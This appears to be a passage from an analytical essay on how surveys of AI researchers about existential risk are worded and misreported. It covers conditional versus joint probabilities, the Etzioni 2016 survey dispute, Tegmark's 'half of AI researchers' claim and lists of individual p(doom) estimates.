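The main reply is that some respondents aren't making a mistake, because they read the question differently. They may take "a bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist when it appears next to "a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement". Tversky and Kahneman tried to prevent this by saying that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement, but 57% still rated the combination as more probable. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The "Conjunction Fallacy" Revisited*, argue that "probable" is itself ambiguous. Readers may think they are being asked which description fits Linda better,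 since otherwise the details about her would be pointless. The error is much rarer when respondents are asked how many women in a group of women like Linda fit each description.

Different readings probably explain a good part of the 85%. They explain the forecasters' answers less well, because the forecasters gave numerical estimates and had no second option to compare with the first.

People can make the error in technology forecasts even without a story. In another experiment by Khemlani and colleagues, participants gave a mean probability of 19% to millions of people living past 100 and 52% to an end to the organ shortage. They gave 22% to both happening, which is higher than their estimate for the first alone. Across all the pairs in that experiment, participants' three answers broke the rules of probability on 61% of trials when they were asked about both events first, and on 46% when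 they were asked about both last. Asking about each event separately first therefore seems to help, but the errors remain common.

The same mistake can be harder to see in answers to an "if" question. *Uncertain deduction and conditional reasoning* gives an example in which somebody puts p at 90%, q given p at 80%, and q at 70%. None of these looks wrong alone, but the first two imply a 72% chance that both p and q are true, which is more than the 70% for q.

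### How answer boxes move probabilities

The probabilities people give also depend on how many options a question lists, an effect called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, propose that people start by dividing the probability equally among the options and then adjust too little towards what they believe.

Suppose a respondent believes an extremely bad outcome has a 2% chance, but gives an answer that is a weighted average of that belief (four fifths) and an equal split across the boxes (one fifth). With five boxes, an equal split gives each box 20%, so the respondent writes 5.6%. With only two boxes, "extremely bad" and "anything else", the same respondent writes 11.6%, still believing the chance is 2%. If the designer instead takes the five-box version and splits "extremely bad" into extinction and other extremely bad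 outcomes, the two new boxes together get about 8.3%.

*Partition–Edit–Count* (Fox and Levav) finds that people asked for a conditional probability tend to divide the possibilities into equal cases, cross out those that the condition excludes and count what is left. Someone who thinks of three cases ("never built", "goes well" and "goes badly") would cross out the first and give "goes badly" a 50% chance. In the studies, small changes in wording and in how events were grouped altered the answers.

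Fox and Clemen found partition dependence even among leading specialists in decision analysis, although in other studies people who knew more about the subject showed less of it. We might therefore expect AI researchers to show more of it when they estimate the consequences of HLMI, which nobody has observed, than when they forecast next year's benchmark scores. But if every answer were pulled towards equal shares, the 2023 median should have been lower for the HLMI question, which had five boxes, than for the question with a single blank, and both medians were 5%. People's preference for round numbers could have hidden a small difference, but the boxes probably had most effect on respondents without a firm view.

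Making the boxes add up to 100% does remove one kind of incoherence. In one experiment that López-Astorga and colleagues review, people estimated how likely an "if" statement was to be true in combination with each of four mutually exclusive cases. The average estimates added up to 207%, and the excess disappeared when the experimenters told participants that the total should be 100%. But a fixed total doesn't show that people believe the division they give.

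### Learning that HLMI exists, or imagining it

A respondent who avoids all these errors still has to decide what kind of assumption to make. Much of the philosophical work goes back to a footnote that Frank Ramsey wrote in 1929, which López-Astorga and colleagues reprint. Ramsey describes two people who are unsure about p and argue over "If p, then q?" by adding p "hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and judging q on that basis. They treat p as news, which can change many of their other beliefs.

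The alternative is to imagine that somebody steps in to make p true and changes as little else as possible. Adams (1970), in *Subjunctive and Indicative Conditionals*, showed the difference with two sentences that *Probabilistic inferences from conjoined to iterated conditionals* (2017) also uses. "If Oswald did not kill Kennedy then someone else did" is true, since somebody shot Kennedy. "If Oswald had not killed Kennedy then someone else would have" is true only if a second assassin was ready to act. Eva, Shear and Fitelson, in *Four Approaches to Supposition*, call the first kind of supposition indicative and the second subjunctive.

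The distinction matters most for people who think HLMI is nearly impossible. Expert E is 95% sure that AI is hard, meaning that progress needs many separate insights and that anyone who did build HLMI would understand it well. E leaves a 5% chance that AI is easy, so that HLMI could emerge from a large enough training run without anybody understanding it. Out of 1,000 futures, E expects this:

| | Futures | Futures with HLMI | Danger if HLMI exists |
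|---|---|---|---|
| AI is hard | 950 | 1 | 2% |
| AI is easy | 50 | 9 | 40% |

E's P(D) is 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. If E learned that HLMI existed, E should conclude that AI had probably been easy, because AI is easy in nine of the ten futures with HLMI. The danger is then 10% × 2% plus 90% × 40%, or about 36%. If E instead imagines somebody producing HLMI by intervention, that gives E no evidence about whether AI is hard. E keeps the original probabilities of 95% for hard and 5% for easy, and the danger is 95% × 2% plus 5% × 40%, or about 4%.

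Both numbers follow from the same beliefs. The 36% is the conditional probability, which drops the futures without HLMI and rescales the rest. The 4% corresponds to what Lewis, in the 1976 paper, called imaging, which moves the probability of each future without HLMI to the most similar future with it. The product rule uses only the conditional probability, so E's joint probability is 1% × 36%, or 0.36%. Using the 4% would give a result about nine times too low. For an expert who already gives HLMI a 90% chance, the news would change very little, so the two answers would usually be close.

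Choosing whether to build something may call for the second kind. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, argue that people deciding what to do should ask what their act would bring about, not what it would be evidence of. By that standard, E should give the 4% to a government that wants to know what would happen if it built HLMI. But if the government had found a workable way to build HLMI, that discovery would be strong evidence for E that AI is easy. By the time the government could actually choose to build it, E's answer should have moved most of the way to 36%.

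The instruction "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist" has the grammar of the first kind, though a respondent could take "for the purpose of this question" to mean that they needn't change their other beliefs. Respondents who are certain that HLMI will never exist have no conditional probability to report, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. Ramsey says that for such a person the question "ceases to mean anything", except as one about what follows from certain laws or hypotheses. They can still imagine HLMI and say how it would turn out, but that answer is of the second kind, and the survey averages it with everyone else's.

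Even people who try to treat the condition as something they have just learned may adjust their answers too little. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012) found in *Updating* that supposing an event changed people's judgements less than learning that it was true. They ran three experiments, the first with 40 undergraduates and decks of 20 cards. These were again toy problems, and nobody seems to have repeated them with AI researchers. If AI researchers behave the same way, E's answer would fall between 4% and 36%.

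A survey could reduce the ambiguity by specifying which supposition respondents should make. It could use "Suppose you learn that a company has built HLMI" for the first and "Suppose somebody managed to build HLMI, even though you are right about how hard it is" for the second.

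## Reading a forecast of late arrival as a judgement of safety

People also misread the answers to surveys. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked a group of eminent researchers when superintelligence would arrive. Most of them thought it was a long way off, and he reported this as evidence that they didn't consider it a threat.

### One question to 193 fellows

According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf in March 2016 to 193 of its fellows, people it honours for sustained contributions to the field. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and had one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows replied, a response rate of 41%.

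| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". By November 2019, when AI Impacts consulted the article, the headline had changed to "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think". The later headline is milder, but it still describes experts' views on danger, and the fellows had answered only a question about development.

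### From a date to a threat

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. As they reconstruct it, Etzioni's argument goes like this:

1. Of the 80 fellows, 74 (92.5%) think superintelligence is more than 25 years away or will never come.
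2. Anything more than 25 years away is "beyond the foreseeable horizon".
3. So these fellows don't think superintelligence is a threat to humanity.

The survey supports step 1, and step 2 is acceptable as a definition of "foreseeable", but step 3 needs a further premise. It would follow if the 74 fellows thought superintelligence would be safe whenever it came, or if a threat more than 25 years away didn't count as a threat. Etzioni didn't ask the fellows how dangerous superintelligence would be or whether a threat that distant would count.

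Two fellows could both be certain that superintelligence will arrive between 2050 and 2080, but one could give a 40% chance of catastrophe if it does and the other 0.1%. Both would answer "more than 25 years", so by Etzioni's argument, neither is worried.

Russell was a real example, since he had answered Etzioni's survey with "more than 25 years" and had been warning about the dangers of advanced AI. Bostrom would have given the same answer. Dafoe and Russell quote him as saying that the experts he surveyed put too little probability on late arrival, and that his book's argument doesn't depend on a breakthrough being near. They add that by Etzioni's logic we should also ignore climate change, since its worst effects are decades away.

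They also say that Etzioni could just as easily have written that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. That would also have been an exaggeration, because someone who picks "more than 25 years" is giving a best guess and may still think there is a fair chance that superintelligence never arrives.

Other outlets repeated the inference. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* sums up the experts' opinion as "Not much", citing only the timing answers and some of the fellows' comments. The article opens with the question of whether its readers will live long enough for a superintelligent AI to enslave them. The answer is a joint probability with a time limit, so the arrival date matters. But "more than 25 years" tells little to a reader who was 20 in 2016 and could expect to live about another 60 years.

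### The survey that asked both questions

Etzioni had complained that Bostrom relied on surveys of researchers for his dates. The main one was *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, which Bostrom ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013. Unlike Etzioni, they asked about danger as well as dates.

Four groups were invited to take the survey. The first column of the table below covers people who attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, many of them critical of grand claims about progress. The other three groups are participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

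| | Philosophy of AI | AGI | Greek association | Top 100 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 43 of 88 | 72 of 111 | 26 of 250 | 29 of 100 | 170 of 549 |
| Response rate | 49% | 65% | 10% | 29% | 31% |
| 50% chance of HLMI (median) | 2048 | 2040 | 2050 | 2050 | 2040 |
| 90% chance of HLMI (median) | 2080 | 2065 | 2093 | 2070 | 2075 |
| On balance bad (mean) | 17% | 12% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
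| Extremely bad (mean) | 18% | 24% | 6% | 8% | 18% |

The last two rows are estimates of P(H given D). They come from the question that AI Impacts later reused, in which respondents assume that HLMI "will at some point exist". Here the worst of the five outcomes was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Respondents as a whole gave the two bad outcomes a combined 31%. This figure depends heavily on the AGI conferences, which supplied 72 of the 170 replies. The top-100 group gave the two bad outcomes 21% and gave the largest share, 40%, to "on balance good".

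Dafoe and Russell report that more than half of the top-100 respondents gave the bad outcomes at least a 15% chance. The mean of 21% can't confirm this, because a few very high answers could have produced it. Dafoe and Russell presumably took the figure from the anonymised individual answers, which Müller and Bostrom put online. With 29 replies, "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people.

The two surveys agree about dates. The typical top-100 respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2050, which was 34 years away when Etzioni ran his survey. Müller and Bostrom also asked how soon machines would greatly surpass humans in most professions once HLMI existed, and the top-100 median was a 50% chance within 30 years. Most of these people would surely have told Etzioni "more than 25 years". The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's own institute, where Dafoe was a research associate, also reports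 that a detailed comparison found the two sets of results similar. Step 3 therefore fails for this group of leading researchers, who expected superintelligence late but, on average, gave HLMI about a one in five chance of turning out badly.

This reading looks more reasonable for the 20 fellows who told Etzioni "never". If they meant it literally, their joint probability of arrival and catastrophe is zero, although we still don't know how dangerous they think superintelligence would be if it were built. But people use "never" loosely. When Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which HLMI would have a given chance of existing, 28 of the 170 respondents ticked "never" for a 90% chance, but only 2 ticked it for a 10% chance. Most of those 28 apparently thought HLMI was possible but weren't confident that it would ever come. Some of Etzioni's fellows may have felt the same about superintelligence.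 Someone who gives it a 30% chance of ever existing and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does might well answer "never", even though their joint probability is 15%.

The Müller and Bostrom survey may have missed the firmest sceptics. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI research, refused to take part in what he called "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed a random sample of 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers, which gave no sign that the missing people expected HLMI later. But three answers are very few, and the comparison covered only dates, so the people who stayed away might still have given lower danger estimates.

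### What a distant date does tell us

Etzioni's survey does provide some information about near-term risk, since the joint probability of arrival and catastrophe by a given date can't exceed P(D) for that date. Suppose a fellow gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2041 and an 80% chance by 2116, and in either case a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it arrives. The joint probability is then 2% for the earlier date and 16% for the later one. A government deciding what to worry about this decade can reasonably care about that difference.

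Even here, the 92.5% figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because the fellows gave a best guess instead of a probability. Someone who thinks there is a 35% chance of superintelligence within 25 years would still answer "more than 25 years".

Etzioni made a more careful claim in an interview the same year than he did in his headline. *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition* (Carmichael, 2016) quotes him as saying that malevolent AI is "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of 50 or 100 years or more. He objected to people treating it as urgent, which is a position about priorities. A person can hold that position and still think superintelligence would be very dangerous.

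Many researchers seem to have thought that AI posed a real problem but not an urgent one. Alexander (2017), in *SSC Journal Club*, discusses AI Impacts' 2016 survey, in which researchers read an argument by Russell about the danger of highly capable AI with badly chosen goals. Of those who answered, 70% thought the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought that working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third of them held both opinions. If Etzioni had written that experts held this view, these answers would have given him some support, but his own survey would not have.

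Whether a late date justifies waiting depends on how long the preparations take. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) that he and Bostrom expected HLMI later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted research to start anyway because making such systems safe would probably take several decades. He conceded that the technical problems might look less daunting after more AI research, or that countries might cooperate once the danger was closer, as they did over ozone-depleting chemicals.

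Research that takes 30 years has to start within a decade if superintelligence is 40 years away, but there is no hurry if superintelligence is 300 years away. Etzioni's answer option "more than 25 years" covers both cases. One fellow commented that it would most likely take centuries, and according to Carmichael many others would have chosen "several centuries" if Etzioni had offered it. Those fellows had a good reason not to hurry, but the published percentages don't show how many of the 54 they were.

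Etzioni later gave a different reason for waiting. A forum post, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, lists the warning signs that he thinks would show that AGI was close, including fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. He compares them to canaries in a coal mine. This argument doesn't depend on AGI being far off, but it does require the signs to appear early enough for people to do the safety work afterwards. If Muehlhauser is right that the work takes decades, the signs would have to appear decades before AGI arrives. Researchers could survey this disagreement directly by asking experts how many years of warning they expect and how many years of work would be needed.

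### What Etzioni conceded

MIT Technology Review added a response from Etzioni, dated November 2, 2016, to the end of Dafoe and Russell's reply. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said Bostrom had accepted a private apology. He agreed that the media had misrepresented what Bostrom's work implied. He said scientists should use data to assess claims about the risk of AI, and that his article had offered "unique data on this topic".

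The data were about arrival dates, so he was repeating the claim in dispute. He didn't mention the survey's lack of a question about danger, Russell's complaint that he had misconstrued Russell's answer, or his own inference from a 25-year forecast that there was no threat. He responded graciously, but acknowledged only that they differed on "many of the details" and that time would tell.

### Do early dates and high danger go together?

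Etzioni's inference would be less bad if people who expect AI late also tended to think it safe, because one could then roughly guess their answer about danger from their date. Alexander complains that popular accounts conflate the two opinions, and says past research has found early dates and high risk estimates to be "only modestly correlated". He gives no figure, and the evidence one can check is limited.

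Müller and Bostrom recount a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973. Almost none expected machines with adult human intelligence within ten years, and the largest group thought they were more than fifty years away. Yet when Michie asked about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, only about half of those who answered called it negligible. Most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

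The four groups in Müller and Bostrom's survey give mixed evidence of a link between expecting HLMI early and thinking it dangerous. People at the AGI conferences expected HLMI earliest and gave the highest chance of an existential catastrophe, 24%. But the philosophy group put that chance at 18% and the top-100 group at 8%, though their 50% dates were only two years apart. The philosophy group also had the later 90% date, 2080 against 2070. Müller and Bostrom note that the theoretical groups differed from the technical ones, and this difference seems to explain more of the gap than timing does. Averages for four groups don't show whether the individuals within them who expect HLMI early also fear it more.

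In *Against a General Factor of Doom*, Heninger (2022) suspected that some people answer every question from a general sense of how grim the future is, so that their opinions about dates, technical difficulty and governments are all equally gloomy. Correlated answers to unrelated questions would be a sign of this. He compared individuals' answers to a few pairs of questions from AI Impacts' 2022 survey, including the chance of HLMI within ten years and the chance of extinction through loss of control, and reported that the answers "didn't look correlated".

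Heninger only did a spot check by eye. At most 162 people answered both questions in that pair, because only 162 got the control question, and a correlation of 0.2 in a group that size is easy to miss on a graph. So his result doesn't contradict Alexander's "modestly". Heninger wasn't sure whether the respondents had thought about each question separately or had no settled view. He also pointed out that they were machine learning researchers, whereas his suspicion was about people who work on AI safety.

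There are good reasons to expect some correlation between arrival dates and danger. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Heninger's essay, argues that it should be strong, because early arrival leaves the world less time to prepare. Expert C's answers moved together in this way.

Another source of correlation is arithmetic. Suppose two people both put P(H given D) at 20%, but one gives the system a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 and the other gives it 30%. Asked for the chance that it causes a catastrophe by 2100, and assuming that harm follows soon after arrival, they should answer 18% and 6%. The person with the earlier dates looks three times as worried, although both think the system would be equally dangerous. A fair test therefore has to compare dates with answers to a question that states the condition, such as AI Impacts' HLMI question, which anyone with the individual answers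 could do.

In a more recent survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people, mostly academic AI researchers, when we *should* build AGI, with answers from "never" to "as fast as possible". These "timelines" were strongly correlated with how seriously respondents took the risk, as we would expect, since people who think AGI is dangerous want it later. The correlation is not evidence of when they expect AGI to arrive.

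Field also asked people whether they agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", and 42% did. The statement puts Etzioni's inference into a single survey item. Someone who expects AGI next year and is sure it will be harmless has to disagree, because they don't think it is far away. Someone who expects it in 2100 and is terrified of it has to disagree too. The answers therefore don't show how many respondents think AGI is safe or how many are worried about it.

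In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% must have agreed with both statements, since 42% and 77% add up to 119%. These respondents may have been inconsistent, or they may think that AGI is too distant for most people to worry about but that specialists should start work on it anyway. That would be a sensible view of a danger that is decades away.

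## Danger estimates reported without their condition

Etzioni treated answers about timing as if they were answers about danger. An estimate of danger can also mislead if the headline omits the assumption behind it. The best-known example is the claim that half of AI researchers think AI is at least 10% likely to wipe out humanity.

### "Half of AI researchers"

The physicist Max Tegmark made this claim twice in an essay for TIME, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023). He describes a hypothetical asteroid that half of all astronomers give at least a 10% chance of wiping out humanity, then writes that in "a recent survey" half of AI researchers gave AI the same chance. He doesn't say which question they answered or what they had to assume. Futurism repeated the sentence in its coverage of the essay. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* quotes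 a slightly different version from the website of the technology critic Tristan Harris, in which humans go extinct "from their inability to control AI".

Tegmark's link leads to the results page of AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Any of three questions could be behind the claim:

| Question | Answers | Result | Did half give at least 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 559 | 48% gave at least 10% | Nearly |
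| Control | 162 | Median of 10% | Yes |
| Broad | 149 | Median of 5% | At most 74 people, or 49.7% |

Tegmark most likely used the 48%, which appears in the summary near the top of the page. Harris's wording matches the control question. The broad question is closest to what Tegmark wrote, because it asks about AI advances causing extinction and doesn't assume HLMI. Its median was 5%, so at least 75 of the 149 people gave 5% or less, and at most 74 gave 10% or more. Katja Grace, who led the survey, wrote in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) that the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. So "half" is roughly right for two of the questions and may be for the third.

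The problem is in the rest of the sentence. If Tegmark did use the 48%, AI Impacts had already dropped the condition in its own summary. Its questionnaire tells respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point. The summary presents their answers as probabilities of an extremely bad long-run effect from "advanced AI", without mentioning that assumption. The full question appears further down the page, but anyone who read only the summary would have taken the 48% for an unconditional forecast.

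Tegmark then shortened "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" to extinction. AI Impacts has since warned that this simplification can mislead if respondents had other outcomes in mind. The question also has no time limit, but Tegmark calls superintelligence a more short-term issue than climate change or most people's retirement planning, so many readers will have pictured the next few decades.

"AI researchers" is also shorthand for the people who answered the survey. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two machine learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) replied. The 48% represents about 268 people. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* puts the response rate at only 4%, which is presumably 162 divided by 4,271. That understates the response rate, because AI Impacts gave the control question to only some of its respondents. Worried researchers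 may still have been more likely to reply. But in 2023 the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so that probably doesn't explain the result.

Finally, the claim leaves out the other half. A quarter of the respondents gave an extremely bad outcome of HLMI a probability of 0%.

Tegmark's asteroid is a good analogy for the HLMI question. Astronomers have already found the asteroid, so they are estimating the danger of something they know exists, and respondents to the HLMI question likewise assume that HLMI exists. Tegmark argues separately that superintelligence is coming, in replies to people who say "There is no asteroid" or "It won't hit us for a long time". He could have written, without weakening his argument, that half of the respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome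 if HLMI is ever built.

Tegmark's sentence fits the newest unconditional answers fairly well, apart from the word "extinction". IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* quotes the 2023 results, in which 38% of respondents gave at least 10% when assuming HLMI, and between 41.2% and 51.4% did so on the three questions without that condition. (The quoted passage has "greater than 10 percent", but it must mean 10% or more, because more than half of a group can't have answered above 10% if its median was 10%.) In 2024 the share across those three questions was about 51%.

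### Putting the condition back, or objecting to it

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines about the 2023 survey were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) made the 5% conditional on AI becoming more intelligent than humans. That is a reasonable paraphrase of the HLMI question but not of the broad question. Both questions had a median of 5%, so reporters could make either claim with the correct number.

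Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, told Scientific American that he had read the questions and declined to take part. He objected partly because some questions have respondents assume that somebody will build HLMI, which not every researcher takes for granted. He thought almost any answer to such questions could be used to support alarming conclusions.

This seems too strong. Assuming something for the sake of a question doesn't commit anyone to believing it, and the results would not have caused alarm if the median had been 0%. But he has a point about how the answers are reported, and sceptics who answer honestly have reason to resent it. A researcher who gives HLMI a 5% chance of ever existing, and a 20% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it does, gives both together a 1% chance. They still count towards the 48% who gave "at least 10%", and TIME, by leaving out the condition,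 puts them among the people who think AI may well kill everyone.

### What survives when the answers are pooled

AI Impacts combines its questions too. Grace's 2022 announcement labels the answers to the broad and control questions "Explicit P(doom)=5-10%", although the two questions give different causes. In its later account of the survey's methods, AI Impacts pools all four questions from 2023. Three had a median of 5% and one had 10%, so it concludes that the median researcher among thousands gives at least a 5% chance of "extinction or similar from advanced AI", however the question is asked.

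The inference works for three of the questions, because a catastrophe from AI within 100 years or from loss of control is also a catastrophe from AI in general. The earlier doubt about how respondents read the control question still applies.

This argument doesn't extend to the HLMI question, because a joint probability can be lower than a conditional one. If a respondent gives 5% assuming HLMI and thinks HLMI is 90% likely, their joint probability is 4.5%. Many people answer exactly 5%, so even slight doubts about HLMI could take the median below the threshold. AI Impacts' footnote on the inference mentions only the general, 100-year and more specific versions, which suggests the inference was meant to cover only those three questions.

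The answers to the broad question are still enough to support "at least 5%", but the HLMI answers add less support than the count of four questions implies. They would support the same conclusion only if nearly everyone thought HLMI was certain to be built, or if the risk from other AI systems made up the difference.

### How large the error is

Suppose a researcher gives a 10% chance of catastrophe if HLMI exists, and a newspaper prints the 10% without the "if". The size of the newspaper's error depends on P(D), the probability that HLMI is built, and therefore on the time limit.

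The AI Impacts question has no time limit, and without one, many researchers would put P(D) close to 100%. With a conditional estimate of 10%, the joint probability is 9.5% if P(D) is 95%, and 9.9% if P(D) is 99%. Tegmark's omission of the condition therefore makes little difference for people who expect HLMI to be built eventually.

Omitting the condition matters much more when the estimate is tied to a date. In the 2022 survey, the estimated chance of HLMI existing by 2059 was 50%. If HLMI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, and the catastrophe follows quickly, the chance of a catastrophe from HLMI by 2059 is 50% × 10%, or 5%. For an earlier deadline, by which HLMI has a 25% chance of existing, it is 2.5%. A reader who takes "10%" as a forecast for the next few decades therefore overestimates the risk by a factor of two to four. The factor is smaller if early arrival is more dangerous.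 For example, if a researcher gives a 14% chance of catastrophe if HLMI arrives by 2059, the joint probability is 50% × 14%, or 7%.

These figures leave out any catastrophe caused by weaker systems.

The share of researchers above a threshold changes differently. If everyone's P(D) by 2059 is 50%, a researcher needs a conditional answer of at least 20% to reach 10% overall. On the control question, 62 of the 162 respondents gave 20% or more, according to a forum reader's count of the public data. If the HLMI answers had the same spread, "half of AI researchers" would become about 38%. Every individual's probability halves, but the headline share falls by only about a quarter because some people's conditional answers were far above 10%.

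### Which catastrophe, if there is one

People can also confuse a conditional probability with its reverse. If 70% of lottery winners bought their tickets in a shop, it doesn't follow that people who buy tickets in a shop have a 70% chance of winning.

In August 2020, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 people at organisations working on AI safety and governance. They summarised the answers in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). The questionnaire asked respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to estimate how likely it was that each of five scenarios, or some other scenario, had been the cause. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios in which powerful AI systems with the wrong goals take control of the future.

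That 50% is the probability that a catastrophe was of a particular kind, given that one has occurred. Somebody cited the survey in an online discussion as evidence of researchers' views on the total risk from AGI. Another reader objected that the survey only compared scenarios, and the first person agreed that they had linked to the wrong survey. The citation was a slip rather than a misunderstanding, but someone who saw the 50% alone could easily mistake it for an estimate of total risk.

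The study also collected estimates of the total risk. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, the median respondent gave about a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%. Multiplying the medians (10% × 50%) gives a rough joint probability of 5% for a catastrophe of one of the three kinds. Someone who read the 50% as the chance that such a catastrophe will happen would overestimate that chance about tenfold.

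The same article also misreports AI Impacts' 2016 survey. The median respondent gave an extremely catastrophic outcome a 5% probability, but the article says that 5% of the experts predicted one. A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents saw a risk of 5% or more, whereas if 5% of experts predicted a disaster, the other 95% might see no risk at all.

### Lists of p(doom)

Individual experts' estimates circulate in lists of people's p(doom). One online table has 39 names, with figures from 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen to at least 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The notes to the table show that the figures answer different questions:

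| Person | Listed figure | Condition | Time limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving, AI safety researcher | 50% | Somebody creates superintelligence | None given | "Doom" |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | None | Ten years from 2026 | Human extinction |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | 50% | People build powerful AI | Ten years after that | Humanity irreversibly damages its future |
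| Holden Karnofsky, formerly of Open Philanthropy | 10–90% | People develop transformative AI very soon | None given | AI takeover |

These estimates can't be used to rank the people who gave them from calm to worried, because they measure different things. Irving's 50% assumes that superintelligence is built. If he thought there was an even chance of that ever happening, his joint probability would be 25%. Hubinger's figure already allows for the chance that nothing dangerous arrives in the next ten years, and it excludes futures in which people survive but have no power.

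In the essay behind his entry, Karnofsky wrote that he didn't have much sympathy for anyone who put the odds of takeover in his scenario below 10% or above 90%. He was describing which opinions he found overconfident, not really giving an estimate, but the table presents those figures as the ends of his own range.

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate known for his work on neural networks, has given two estimates of the danger, 10–20% and more than 50%. The higher one is his own impression, and the lower one is "all-things-considered". *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes the higher figure and labels it a personal estimate. A writer can therefore make Hinton sound moderately or extremely worried without misquoting him.

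The 20% listed for Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, is more informative because the note shows how he arrived at it in 2023. His inputs included a 50% probability that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade, and a probability of more than 50% that AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. The product of these two is more than 25%, which is higher than the 20% listed.

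Bengio said "around, like, 20 per cent", so he may have been speaking loosely. He may also have allowed for a chance that an attack on humanity fails. If the first two factors are 50% each, an 80% chance that the attack succeeds brings the result to 20%. It is unclear from the note whether he did this.

Either way, Bengio's 20% already includes the 50% chance that human-level AI arrives within ten years. Dividing 20% by 50% gives a P(H given D) of about 40%, which is the figure to compare with Irving's 50%. The two conditional estimates are fairly close, although human-level AI is a lower bar than superintelligence and the two men may mean different things by catastrophe. Irving looks two and a half times as worried in the list because his conditional estimate appears beside Bengio's unconditional one.

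Reports can also omit or change the period an estimate covers. In September 2026 Hubinger wrote that there was a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports this correctly in the body of the article, but the headline gives no date and the summary at the top has "this decade", which ends in about four years. If the risk were spread evenly over Hubinger's ten years, a 10% chance would be about 4% by the end of 2030.

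Two estimates from the same person are much more useful than one. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has given a p(doom) of about 12% and a probability of at least 9% for extinction by 2050. If he counts that extinction as part of doom, it makes up at least three quarters of his total estimate, which readers couldn't learn from the 12% alone.

### Christiano in 2023 and 2026

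Paul Christiano has been unusually careful to separate his estimates, and his case shows how little of that care reaches a headline. In April 2023 he published a set of figures, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* lays out:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most humans die within 10 years of building powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within 10 years of building powerful AI | 46% |

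He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete. The 46% is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for most humans dying in other ways, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for other ways of ruining the future, such as a permanent dystopia. The 20% is the sum of 11% for deaths from a takeover and the same 9%.

The last two figures cover the ten years after somebody builds powerful AI, so neither is an estimate of the risk by a particular date, such as 2033. The wording leaves it unclear whether they also allow for the chance that nobody ever builds it. This makes little difference if Christiano thought powerful AI was almost certain to come eventually.

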